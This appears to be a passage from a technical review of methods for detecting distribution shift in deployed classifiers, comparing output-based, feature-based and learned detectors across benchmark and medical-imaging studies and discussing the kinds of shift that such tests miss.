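The class-score test's lead was largest at intermediate sample sizes. With 500 cases, it found 65% of the shifts, while the next best method, MMD on the untrained autoencoder, found 53%. With 10 cases, the two were practically equal. With 10,000, KS tests on the untrained autoencoder's features were two percentage points behind the class-score test.

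A gap of two percentage points is too small to rank two detectors. Ten types of shift, two datasets, three proportions of altered images and five random splits make 300 comparisons, so two points correspond to six of them. The researchers also used the same training images throughout, so the five splits don't show how much the results would vary between classifiers trained on different data.

The predicted-label test did much worse than the test on the classifier's scores, and it had the lowest detection rate of all at 10,000 cases. An operator who has the scores but monitors only the labels loses a lot of statistical power, at least for shifts like these.

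A test at the 0.05 level that ignored the data would raise an alarm 5% of the time, so a rate of 0.22 is well above chance, though far too low for an operator to rely on. Rabanser and colleagues describe rates above 0.5 as better than chance, but that threshold applies to guessing between two equally likely answers.

### Which shifts the class-score test found

The results vary greatly by type of shift, which the averages don't show. The next table compares the class-score test with MMD on the untrained autoencoder, the best of the kernel tests.

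| Shift | Class scores, 100 cases | Class scores, 1,000 | Class scores, 10,000 | Autoencoder and MMD, 100 | Autoencoder and MMD, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Medium noise | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Strong noise | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Small image changes | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Medium image changes | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
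| Large image changes | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Adversarial changes | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Class thinning | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Thinning and medium changes | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| One class and medium changes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each rate comes from only 30 comparisons, so its standard error can be as large as nine percentage points. The rate of 0.10 for weak noise means three alarms in 30, compared with the one or two expected without any shift. If the pixel values run from 0 to 255, as is usual, noise with a standard deviation of 1 is invisible, and a good classifier's predictions should barely change. The paper's text lists medium noise as both an easy and a hard shift, but at these rates it is clearly hard to detect.

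The result for class thinning is more surprising, because this is pure label shift, which Lipton and colleagues designed the method to detect. The size of the shifts explains much of the result. Removing a tenth of one class lowers its share from 10% to about 9.1%. Even if an operator had the true labels of 10,000 cases from each distribution and knew which class to test, a test at the 0.05 level would detect that change less than 60% of the time. Correcting for testing all ten classes would lower that rate to about 25%.

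Removing half of the class is easy to detect with 10,000 cases. If the class-score test always detected the removal of half or all of the class, and detected the removal of a tenth once in ten attempts, its overall rate would be 21 out of 30, or 0.70. The published average doesn't prove that this happened, but it is consistent with a test that works well for label shift and was averaged over three settings, one of them nearly impossible to detect.

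The share of altered images mattered for the other types too. With 100 cases, the class-score test found 25% of the shifts when 10% of the images were altered, 53% when half were altered and 64% when all were altered. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that methods for finding individual outliers may work better when only 10% are altered, but they didn't test such methods in the benchmark.

### Why the class scores did well

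Rabanser and colleagues call the success of the class-score test surprising but don't run experiments to explain it. Several explanations are plausible, and the published rates are enough to check some of them.

The class-score test does better partly because it corrects for fewer comparisons. It makes ten, the PCA and autoencoder tests make 32, and a test on raw CIFAR-10 pixels makes 3,072. According to the formula for the critical value, detecting a gap of a given size takes an effective sample only 19% larger with 32 comparisons than with ten, and about twice as large with 3,072. The differences in the benchmark were much bigger. The class-score test found 47% of the shifts with 50 cases, while the pixel test and the trained autoencoder's KS tests needed 500 cases to find as many. The lighter correction therefore explains only a small part of the advantage.

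The classifier's training is a more likely explanation. The network learned to keep the differences that separate one class from another, whereas PCA and autoencoders keep whatever helps describe or reconstruct the image. The results in the second table fit this. For the four types of shift that consist only of image changes or adversarial changes, the class-score test found 85% with 1,000 cases, and MMD on the autoencoder found 65%. For the three types of noise, the class-score test found 40% and MMD on the autoencoder found 46%. Rotating a digit by 90 degrees or attacking the classifier changes the features the classifier relies on, but noise can alter every pixel and still leave the digit easy to read.

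This is still indirect evidence, because the detectors differed in more than their training. A clean experiment would compare the outputs of a trained classifier with those of an identical untrained one. The closest is Lipton and colleagues' 2018 experiment with digits, in which more training gave the test more power, but it covered only label shift.

There is stronger evidence that the confidence in the scores helps detect shifts. With 100 cases, the predicted-label test found less than half as many shifts as the class-score test, even though both used the same classifier and images. Many of the alterations to the images must have changed the scores without detectably changing how often each class was predicted. Confidence doesn't always fall when the inputs shift, though, since Sun and Lampert's network was very sure about random pixels.

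The choice of test also matters. Class scores were the best summary of the images to use with KS tests, but not with MMD. With MMD, they did worse than the untrained autoencoder's features at every window size, and worse than raw pixels with 1,000 cases. A likely reason is that a confident classifier gives most classes scores very close to 0, where MMD is insensitive to changes that a KS test detects easily. Running MMD on the logarithms of the scores could check this, but the benchmark did not include that test.

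The domain classifier does poorly with small windows partly because it uses half the images for training. With ten cases from each side, it trains on ten images and must classify at least nine of the other ten correctly for a significant result. With 100 from each side, it must get at least 61 of 100 right after training on the other 100. The class-score test uses no window cases for training. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the domain classifier was still 12 points behind at 10,000 cases. The domain classifier does have the advantage that it can rank the window's images by how unlike the reference they look. Rabanser and colleagues used this ranking to find typical examples of a shift and to choose images for labelling.

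The ranking also depends on the choice of shifts. The average weights the ten types equally, and at least six include changes that make the images harder to classify. If the benchmark had included only the three types of noise, the autoencoder would have ranked ahead at 1,000 cases. There is no reason to think that a hospital's scanner faults and changes in patients occur in the same proportions as the shifts in this benchmark.

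### Very small windows

The strongest challenge with small windows came from Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. Their detector, the Detectron, asks how easily a new classifier can disagree with the deployed one about the window:

1. Train a new classifier of the same kind on the original training data, and reward it for giving different predictions from the deployed classifier on the window's cases.
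2. Keep the reward so small that disagreeing about the whole window is worth less than classifying one more training case correctly.
3. Train further classifiers, up to five in all, to disagree about the cases on which the earlier ones still agreed.
4. Do the same with many samples of ordinary held-out cases, and raise an alarm if disagreement is unusually common in the real window.

The idea is that classifiers that fit the training data will mostly agree on familiar cases. The training data allow many different answers for unfamiliar cases, so a new classifier can change its predictions there without losing accuracy elsewhere. A second version of the detector applies a KS test to the entropy of the classifiers' averaged predictions, which measures how uncertain they are.

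Ginsberg and colleagues used natural shifts instead of simulated ones. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph nodes from several hospitals, and classifiers check these images for cancer. The third collection contains heart-disease records from several countries. The classifiers' performance dropped on all three. The table gives detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 5%, from 100 randomly chosen windows of each size.

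| Data and window size | Output test | Domain classifier | Detectron (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, 10 cases | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10.1, 50 cases | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Camelyon17, 10 cases | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| Camelyon17, 50 cases | 0.87 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Heart disease, 10 cases | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Heart disease, 50 cases | 0.46 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The output test here is black-box shift detection, which the paper describes as KS tests on softmax outputs. With ten cases, it was barely better than raising alarms at random. On Camelyon17, it was nearly as good as the Detectron by 50 cases, and on the heart-disease data it caught up at about 100. On CIFAR-10.1, it still missed 88% of the windows of 50 cases, even though the shift made the classifier less accurate.

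In the heart-disease comparison, some of the difference in results could come from the models used. The Detectron and the domain classifier used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, while the output test used a small neural network with similar accuracy. On the two image collections, the Detectron's lead with ten cases is too large to be due to chance, since the standard errors are at most five points.

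With its default settings, the Detectron requires the operator to train up to 500 classifiers to learn how much disagreement is normal for a given window size, and up to five more for every new window. Ginsberg and colleagues note that each needs only a little extra training, because it can start from the deployed classifier. But the operator also needs the original labelled training data, which a hospital using a vendor's product won't have. For a clinic that sees 1,000 patients a week, waiting for 100 cases instead of ten adds less than a day. The Detectron is more attractive where cases are rare and each error is serious.

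### A domain classifier with enough data

In 2024, Koch and colleagues ranked the methods in nearly the opposite order from the 2019 benchmark. They trained a ResNet-50 to grade diabetic eye disease in five classes, using a collection of 130,486 retinal images. They compared a domain classifier, the class-score test and a version of MMD with a trainable kernel. The domain classifier performed best overall and was the only method to detect a change in the patients' sex.

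The results probably reversed mainly because the domain classifier had more training data. In 2019, it learned from half of a window, whereas Koch and colleagues gave it a separate set of training images from both sides. To detect a change to lower-quality images every time, the domain classifier used 500 deployment images for training and another 500 for the test. The class-score test received only the second 500. The study therefore compares the methods on a fixed test sample and doesn't show which is better when both have the same total number of deployment images. For the change in patients' sex, the domain classifier needed 30,000 training images from each side and still detected only 79% of the shifts.

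The domain classifier's detection rate also depended on its design. In the experiment on image quality with 1,000 training images per side and 100 test images, it detected 81% of the shifts with a ResNet-50 and 74% with a ResNet-18. With a shallow network of four convolutional layers, it detected 6%, which is about the false-alarm rate. Shrinking the images from 512 to 96 pixels across reduced the ResNet-50's rate from 81% to 45%. The class-score test avoids these design choices because it uses a classifier that already exists.

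Koch and colleagues partly blame the Bonferroni correction for the class-score test's weakness. With five classes, the correction increases the required sample by a factor of about 1.4, which can explain some missed shifts but not a complete failure to detect a change. They also argue, more convincingly, that the test can detect only shifts that systematically change the classifier's predictions, and that grading eye disease doesn't require a network to learn to recognise a patient's sex.

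A domain classifier also takes time to detect a shift, because it must first be trained on shifted images. In a clinic with 1,000 patients a week, collecting 500 images for training and 500 for the test takes a week. Detecting a shift that needs 30,000 training images would take more than half a year.

### A thousand classes

CIFAR-10 and MNIST are small collections by current standards. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, NeurIPS 2023) repeated the comparison on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and three networks. It used 49,000 images as the reference and drew windows of 10 to 1,000 images from the remaining 1,000, with 15 random splits. The shifts included noise, rotation, zooming out, adversarial changes and two collections of unusual photographs.

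The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a shifted window a stronger alarm signal than an unshifted one. It is 50% for a useless detector and 100% for a perfect one. The table gives the results for one of the networks, ResNet50. "Inner features" are the numbers from the layer just before the class scores.

| Detector | 10 cases | 100 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
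| KS on class scores | 61% | 89% | 100% |
| KS on inner features | 72% | 75% | 86% |
| MMD on class scores | 54% | 73% | 85% |
| MMD on inner features | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| Coverage-based detection | 78% | 93% | 100% |

Among the older methods, the class-score test was again the best with 100 cases or more, even with a correction for testing 1,000 scores. As in 2019, it did better with KS tests than with MMD. MMD had a reference set of only 1,000 images, which made it less effective in the largest windows but hardly mattered in small ones. With ten cases, inner features gave better results than class scores on this network.

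The new method, coverage-based detection, did best with small and medium windows. With windows of 50 images, its AUROC was at least 94% on all three networks, compared with 82% to 89% for the class-score test. The method computes one confidence value for each image from the entropy of the class scores. It uses the reference sample to set ten confidence thresholds and calculate a minimum share of images that should exceed each one. If too few of the window's images exceed the thresholds, it adds up the shortfalls and applies a t-test.

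This method also tests the classifier's outputs, so its success supports the general approach. It suggests that with 1,000 classes, a single measure of confidence can be more powerful than 1,000 separate tests. But the method detects only falls in confidence, so it could miss a shift that makes the network more confident, such as Sun and Lampert's bobcat photographs. Its t-test also treats the ten values from each image as if they came from ten different images. The AUROC doesn't depend on an alarm threshold, so it can't show whether the test's false-alarm rate is correct. An operator should set the threshold by running the test on windows without a shift.

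Bar-Shalom and colleagues also emphasise speed. With a simulated reference of a million cases, their method took about half a millisecond per window and the class-score test took 97 seconds, which they say makes the class-score test unusable in practice. That claim is too strong, because most operators don't need a reference that large and a clinic that tests once a week can wait 97 seconds. Sorting the reference scores once and storing them would also remove most of the computation.

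### Information lost before the last layer

*MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024; first version 2023) provides the best test of why class scores work and what they miss. It keeps the class-score test's procedure and replaces only the numbers that go into it. For each image, it records the signals passing through one of the network's inner layers and measures how far this pattern is from the average pattern for each class in the training data. With ten classes, this gives ten distances per image instead of ten class scores, so both versions use ten KS tests and the same Bonferroni correction.

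The experiments covered five collections of images, three types of shift (noise, blur and image changes), six strengths and three shares of altered images. The researchers repeated each test 1,500 times. The average power was:

| Window size | Class scores | Inner-layer distances |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| 100 | 24.7% | 40.7% |
| 1,000 | 59.2% | 80.4% |

Because the number of tests is the same, the correction can't explain the difference. The inner layer contained information about the shift that the class scores had lost. Blur on MNIST was the most extreme case. With the strongest blur applied to half the images and windows of 100, the inner-layer distances detected 92% of the shifts and the class scores detected 5%. The inner layers come from the same trained classifier, so this result is compatible with the idea that training for the task produces useful features, but it also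 shows that the final scores are not the best place to read them.

The average powers mean little on their own, because they depend on how strong the tested shifts were. Arnal and colleagues chose strengths ranging from almost undetectable to very easy to detect. With 100 cases, the class-score test found 25% of their shifts, compared with 47% in 2019, but this doesn't mean the test had become worse.

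The advantage also varied between collections. On MNIST, distances from the last inner layer averaged 52% power, compared with 25% for class scores. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, the same distances averaged 45% and class scores averaged 46%. Distances from two layers further back reached 54%, so the choice of layer can determine whether the method helps.

For label shift, Arnal and colleagues expected no improvement and found none. They argue that the class scores already summarise the network's information about the label. Using the scores and the distances together gave unimpressive results, which they attribute to the stricter correction. But going from 10 tests to 20 increases the required sample by only about 12%, so there may be another reason, such as the scores and distances containing much of the same information.

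A developer with full access to the network can obtain inner-layer distances almost as easily as class scores, since they need no new model. They also require the labelled training images, or at least the stored class averages. They cannot be computed for a product that exposes only its outputs.

### What the recent repetitions add

Two recent papers appear to confirm earlier comparisons but add less evidence about output tests than one might expect. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced D3M, a method related to the Detectron that needs less computation and no new training after deployment. D3M replaces the classifier's last layer with one that represents a range of plausible weights. It draws many sets of predictions from this range and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the classifier's normal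 predictions. It raises an alarm if that rate is unusually high compared with the rates on reference data.

The later paper's table includes the output test on CIFAR-10.1, Camelyon17 and the heart-disease data. The test's nine detection rates and their error margins are identical to those in the 2022 paper. The papers share an author, and the simplest explanation is that the numbers come from the earlier experiments, so they don't count as independent confirmation.

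The significance levels don't match either. Nguyen and colleagues say they used a level of 0.10 for all experiments, while the 2022 rates are for 0.05. If they did carry the older rates over, D3M was allowed twice as many false alarms as its rivals. D3M still did far better than the output test with ten cases from Camelyon17, detecting 89% of the shifts compared with 16%. On the heart-disease data, its results varied widely between runs. With 20 cases it detected 25% of the shifts, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, while the output test detected 22%.

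The paper's new evidence comes from a model that uses hospital records to predict whether a patient will die within 14 days. The researchers trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to increasingly older groups. Its performance fell, and all the monitors they compared detected the change, so a more complicated method had no clear advantage in detection here. Their case for D3M depends more on it raising fewer alarms when performance had hardly changed.

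In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, mainly at the Turkish online retailer Trendyol, repeated the 2019 benchmark's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with all ten types of shift. They wanted to check their software before using it on a table with 137.5 million rows. They report detection rates that differ from the published ones by 0.030 to 0.053 on average.

Their reproduction covered KS tests on raw pixels and on random projections, and MMD. It is good evidence that the 2019 rates for these methods are roughly right. It did not include the classifier's outputs, so it leaves the class-score test's rates unchecked. An average difference of three to five points is larger than that test's lead over the untrained autoencoder at 10,000 cases, though its 12-point lead at 500 cases looks more reliable.

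On the retailer's own data, the KS tests raised an alarm in 100% of cases, whether or not there was a shift. Pullu and colleagues traced this to columns that resemble identification numbers, combined with differences in how the reference and current data were sampled. If the reference data comes from one range of customer numbers and the current data from another, the gap between the two distributions is close to 1 even if customers' behavior hasn't changed. Class scores don't contain identification numbers, so this isn't evidence against the class-score test. But it shows that one irrelevant column can make a monitor useless if the monitor raises an alarm whenever any column changes.

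### Choosing between the detectors

Some alternatives did better than the class-score test, but only under particular conditions, and most of them require something an operator may not have.

| Detector | What it needs besides recent class scores | Where it did better |
|---|---|---|
| Detectron | Labelled training data and the means to train new classifiers | Windows of 10 to 50 cases |
| Domain classifier | The images themselves, and hundreds or thousands of deployment cases for training | Retinal shifts with little effect on the grading |
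| Inner-layer distances | Access to the network and class averages from its training data | Noise, blur and image changes |
| Coverage-based detection | Nothing | Windows of about 50 to 100 cases with 1,000 classes |

The 2019 result holds up best for an operator who has only the outputs, can wait for at least 100 cases, and mainly cares about changes that affect the classifier's task. In that situation, the class-score test takes little computation, has only two settings to tune (the window size and the significance level), and beat PCA, autoencoders and standard kernel tests on most of the shifts researchers tried. With many classes, it makes sense to add a single test on confidence and split the significance level between the two tests.

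Class scores are not always the best representation for detecting shifts. A developer who controls the network should at least compare them with features from an inner layer, using the faults and patient groups that the product is likely to encounter. If unlabelled deployment images accumulate anyway, the developer can also train a domain classifier on them every few months to look for slower or subtler changes, while running the class-score test every week.

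## Shifts the tests cannot see

A test on a classifier's outputs can detect only shifts that change those outputs. Some shifts don't, because they affect something the classifier ignores or because two effects cancel out. Others leave even the images unchanged, so no test on unlabelled data can detect them. The table lists the main types of shift that these tests miss, by cause.

| Cause | Predicted-label test | Class-score test | Feature-based test |
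|---|---|---|---|
| The diagnostic criteria change but the images don't | blind | blind | blind |
| Prevalence rises while sensitivity falls | can be blind | can be blind | may detect it |
| Only a small group of patients changes | weak | weak | weak |
| The images change in a way the classifier ignores | blind | blind | may detect it |
| Scores change only in how they occur together | can be blind | blind | may detect it |
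| Someone matches the outputs to the reference | blind | blind | harder to deceive |

A singular confusion matrix, which can hide a swap between two diseases from the predicted-label test, belongs on the same list.

### Changed criteria, unchanged images

Suppose a classifier flags 100 of every 1,000 X-rays. Under the current criteria, 100 of the 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and the classifier flags 80 of them. A medical society then decides that a fainter shadow also counts as pneumonia. Another 60 patients now have the diagnosis, but the classifier flags only five of them. Sensitivity falls from 80% to 53%, and missed cases rise from 20 to 75 per 1,000.

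The images are the same as before, so the scores and predicted labels are too. A monitor testing at the 0.05 level will raise an alarm in about 5% of windows, as it did under the old criteria. A feature-based test or a domain classifier would do no better, because both also depend only on the images.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) checked this on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, a US lender. Four monitors tracked the credit model's scores, its input features, the entropy of its predictions and its confidence. The feature and score monitors reacted strongly when Solozobov altered the input features. Changing only which loans counted as defaults left all four monitors' values exactly the same in every time window. None of the monitors used the labels, so this result was logically certain and doesn't measure their quality.

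Solozobov suggests that disagreement between several models could reveal concept shift. This can't work if the models are fixed and the inputs are unchanged, because each model will give the same answers as before, so they will disagree just as often. It could work if someone retrains one of the models on recent labels, but then the monitor needs labels.

In deployment, the only label available is usually the classifier's own prediction, which can't change unless the input features do. Pullu and colleagues simulated some shifts that left every row of features unchanged. Their tests could still respond because they had been given an extra column containing an artificial target, which the shifts changed.

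Label-free monitors catch some concept shifts because the inputs often change at the same time. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) describes unsupervised detectors in general as relying on the assumption that the two change together. That assumption was reasonable for COVID-19, which brought new patients as well as a new diagnosis, but it is not reasonable for a revised guideline, which takes effect on a particular date without changing who comes to the clinic.

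Sometimes the people who label the images change how they label them while the disease stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning* (2026), a Delft University of Technology thesis focused on medical imaging, studies this as "annotation shift". No output test can detect it either. Measured accuracy may fall even though the classifier is as useful to patients as before, so an operator who sees this should check whether the new labels are still comparable with the old ones.

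### Changes that cancel out

In the next example, the images do change, but the flag rate stays the same. Prevalence doubles from 10% to 20% while sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and specificity stays at 0.9. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged, with the disease | 90 | 100 |
| Flagged, without the disease | 90 | 80 |
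| Total flagged | 180 | 180 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 100 |

The predicted-positive rate is 18% both before and after the shift, so the predicted-label test cannot detect the shift however large the window is, even though missed cases have risen tenfold. In the earlier formula for the flag rate, the two changes cancel in the term prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08 before and 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.08 after. Lipton and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes label shift, in which the appearance of the disease stays the same, and a fall in sensitivity means that the appearance has changed.

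Following up only the flagged patients would make the classifier look better than before, because the share of them who have the disease rises from 50% to 56%.

Whether the class-score test reacts depends on why sensitivity fell. Suppose first that a new machine makes the signs of disease fainter in every patient. Before the change, 80 of the 100 sick patients and 9 of the 900 healthy ones scored above 0.8. Afterwards, only 40 of the 200 sick patients and 8 of the 800 healthy ones did. The share of scores above 0.8 fell from 8.9% to 4.8%, a gap of 4.1 percentage points. With a reference set of 5,000 cases, the critical value falls to that gap only when the window contains about 1,400 cases, and even then the test could miss the shift almost half the time.

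Now suppose that the 100 additional patients have a new form of the disease that the classifier can't detect. It gives them the same distribution of scores as healthy patients and flags 10% of them. Together with the 90 it flags among the original patients, that makes 100 out of 200, which is the same sensitivity of 0.5. But this time the additional patients have replaced healthy patients with the same distribution of scores, so the overall distribution hasn't changed, and neither the class-score test nor the predicted-label test can detect the shift. A feature-based test may still detect it if the new disease leaves a visible trace in the images, but otherwise true labels are needed.

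Those labels should come from patients the classifier did not flag. In this example, 1.2% of unflagged patients have the disease before the change and 12.2% have it afterwards. If the clinic checked 50 unflagged patients at random and raised an alarm at three or more missed cases, it would detect the change about 95% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. The clinic can therefore use 50 labels to detect a change that it couldn't detect from thousands of unlabelled predictions, if it can diagnose the disease reliably.

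### Small groups in a large population

A severe fault may affect only a few patients. Suppose children make up 5% of a clinic's patients, and a new machine for children shifts their scores by D = 0.5. The adults' scores stay the same. At any score t, the distribution function for the whole clinic is a weighted average:

F(t) = 0.05 × F(t) for children + 0.95 × F(t) for adults

The adult part cancels when we subtract the window from the reference, so the overall gap is 0.05 times the gap for children. Apart from sampling error, the overall D is at most 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. With 2,000 reference cases and a window of 500, the critical value is 0.068. Lowering it to 0.025 would take a window of about 3,200 cases and a reference of 20,000. The predicted-label test has the same problem. If the flag rate for children rises from 10% to 60%, the clinic's overall rate rises by only 2.5 percentage points.

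Testing the children separately works much better. The reference contains about 100 of them and the window about 25, which gives an effective sample size of 20 and a critical value of 0.30. A shift of 0.5 would nearly always exceed that. With so few cases, a permutation test is safer than the standard formula.

The operator often doesn't know in advance which group will change, and testing many groups requires a correction for multiple comparisons. The next table assumes a two-class classifier, 20 groups that each make up 5% of the patients, and the same 2,000 and 500 cases.

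| Tests | Critical D, all patients | Critical D, each group |
|---|---|---|
| One overall test | 0.068 | not tested |
| 20 group tests | not tested | 0.41 |
| Both, with half the significance level each | 0.074 | 0.43 |

Group tests can find a large shift in one group but rarely detect a moderate shift that affects everyone. A shift of 0.1 in all patients is above the overall critical value but far below the critical value for each group. Running both overall and group tests raises the overall critical value only from 0.068 to 0.074, so the overall test loses little sensitivity. The earlier simulation with four breast-cancer sites also showed the benefit of running both, because its central monitor missed many shifts that affected a single site.

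The overall test can also detect a change that the group tests cannot. If the share of children rises from 5% to 15% but the distribution of scores within each group stays the same, the group tests have no shift to detect. If the two groups' scores differ by D = 0.5, the overall distribution shifts by 0.05. A chi-square test on the number of patients in each group would detect this change more easily.

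It is best to choose a few groups beforehand, based on which patients a failure would harm most and which use different equipment.

### Features the classifier ignores

Training a classifier to detect pneumonia, like training Koch and colleagues' eye-disease classifier, is unlikely to teach it to recognise a patient's sex, so a change in the mix of men and women may barely affect its scores. Weak noise in the 2019 benchmark was hard to detect for a similar reason.

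Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues tested this on three kinds of real medical images in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024; revised version at the MICCAI conference, 2025).

| Images | Classifier's task | Reference | Deployment window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, two collections | pneumonia | 2,000 images | 100 to 1,000 images |
| Mammograms | breast density, four classes | 1,000 exams of four images | 50 to 250 exams |
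| Retinal photographs | diabetic eye disease that needs referral | 1,000 images | 100 to 1,000 images |

They created prevalence shifts in all of these by resampling the test cases. They also changed the share of women among the chest X-rays, the mix of scanners for the mammograms and one of the chest collections, and the mix of sources for the retinal photographs, which ranged from high-quality clinical images to phone pictures. For each setting, they drew new samples 200 times and counted how often each detector raised an alarm.

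The output test was the class-score test. The feature-based tests used an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of features, then reduced the list to 32 numbers and applied MMD with a permutation test. The researchers compared several encoders. One had random weights, one was the pneumonia, density or eye-disease classifier itself, and one had learned to classify everyday photographs. Others were self-supervised, meaning they had learned from unlabeled images.

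For prevalence shifts, the output test was clearly the best. Even with 1,000 images, the feature-based tests found fewer than half of these shifts on average. But the feature-based tests did better when the patients or the equipment changed. On chest X-rays, the output test found under 5% of the gender shifts, which is no better than raising alarms at random. With 250 mammography exams, it found 25% of the scanner shifts, while every feature-based test except the one with random weights found at least 80%.

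The gender shifts were hard for the output test to detect because they changed the overall score distribution so little. In one setting, the share of women fell from 44% to 25%, which moves the distribution by 0.19 times the difference between men's and women's scores. With 2,000 reference images and a window of 1,000, the critical value for one score is 0.053. Even if men's and women's scores differed by D = 0.25, a large difference, the overall shift would be 0.048 and the test would often miss it. A feature that separates men from women almost perfectly would shift by nearly 0.19.

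The self-supervised encoders supplied such features, and tests on them detected 85% of gender shifts on average with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. The classifier's own inner features did worse. Even with large windows, neither they nor the features from the encoder trained to classify photographs revealed the fall from 44% to 25% in one of the chest collections. Training for a task can remove information irrelevant to that task well before the last layer, so using an inner layer, which helped Arnal and colleagues detect blur and noise, doesn't necessarily solve this problem. A self-supervised encoder trained only on everyday photographs worked about as well as those trained on medical images, so a hospital doesn't need to train its own.

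Patients' records usually include their sex, and a chi-square test on the numbers of men and women would almost always detect a fall in one sex's share from 44% to 25% with a window of 250. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that this kind of monitoring covers only recorded attributes, which may not include a new imaging protocol.

A shift that leaves the distribution of scores unchanged can still lower accuracy if the scores are not calibrated for the new patients. For example, the classifier could give women the same distribution of scores as men but be wrong about women more often. If the scores stay calibrated, accuracy does not change, because a calibrated two-class classifier that flags every score above 0.5 has an accuracy equal to the average score it gives the class it predicts. The study counted alarms but did not report how much the gender and scanner shifts reduced accuracy,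 so some of the shifts that the output test missed may have been harmless.

### Combining output tests and feature-based tests

The two kinds of test have different weaknesses, so Roschewitz and colleagues combined them in a detector called "Duo". It computes one p-value for each class score and one from the feature-based test, then applies the Bonferroni correction to all of them. With 1,000 images, Duo detected nearly every shift in the study more than 80% of the time.

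Adding the test reduces power very little. For the four-class mammography task, the threshold for each p-value falls from 0.0125 to 0.01, and the class-score tests need only about 4% more cases to detect the same gap. But Duo needs the images and a second network, so a hospital that receives only scores from a vendor can't use it.

On the mammograms, the output test's false-alarm rate was slightly high, probably because the four images in each exam are correlated, and this raised Duo's rate too. The output test's 25% detection rate for scanner shifts is therefore, if anything, slightly overstated. An operator using Duo on grouped images should compute all of its p-values by permuting whole exams.

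After an alarm, a second stage tries to identify the type of shift:

1. Estimate the new prevalence from the classifier's scores, and resample the reference cases to match it.
2. Repeat the feature-based test. If the difference has disappeared, attribute the alarm to prevalence.
3. If the difference remains, covariate shift is present. Repeat the output test as well. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, conclude that prevalence has also changed.

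With 1,000 images, this procedure correctly identified 95% of the prevalence shifts and 85% of the mixed shifts on average. It would fail on the cancelling example, because the outputs look the same as before and the estimated prevalence stays near 10%. If the feature-based test detected the new form of the disease, the procedure would report only covariate shift, even though the true prevalence had doubled. The researchers created their mixed shifts by varying prevalence and scanner or gender separately, so the effects are unlikely to cancel as completely as in the example.

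The pattern is similar in tabular data. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt, 2021) compared detectors on 21 datasets, mostly with fewer than 40 columns. The classifier was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The table gives detection rates with 1,000 cases. The feature test applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each column.

| Shift | Class-score test | Feature test | Both combined |
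|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the largest class removed | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Weak noise | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cases unlike the average made rarer | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Only half the cases kept, chosen for resembling the smallest class | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two rows describe selection bias, where a case's features affect whether it enters the data. A new rule about which patients get an X-ray would cause this bias. The class-score test missed more than half of the shifts in the last row, although the feature test found every one.

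These rates aren't comparable with other studies' rates. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt averaged the p-values from five runs and counted a detection only if the average was below the threshold, which is much stricter than a single test. The combined detector also had an advantage because they set its threshold from 100 comparisons of unshifted data, not at the Bonferroni level. For the class-score test on two-class problems, the same method gave an average threshold of 0.089, compared with 0.025 under Bonferroni. Part of that gap arises because Bonferroni corrects for two tests that are really one. The rest may come from ties, since a random forest can produce only a limited number of different scores.

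### Scores that change only in combination

In the next example, the only change is in which scores occur together, and the class-score test can't detect it. Each row describes a third of the cases.

| Reference scores for A, B and C | Window scores for A, B and C |
|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |

In both samples, each class has scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 equally often, and the classifier predicts each class for a third of the cases, so neither test can detect the shift. Yet the second most likely disease has changed for every patient. When the classifier predicted A, the runner-up used to be B and now it is C, which matters if doctors use the runner-up to decide what to rule out next.

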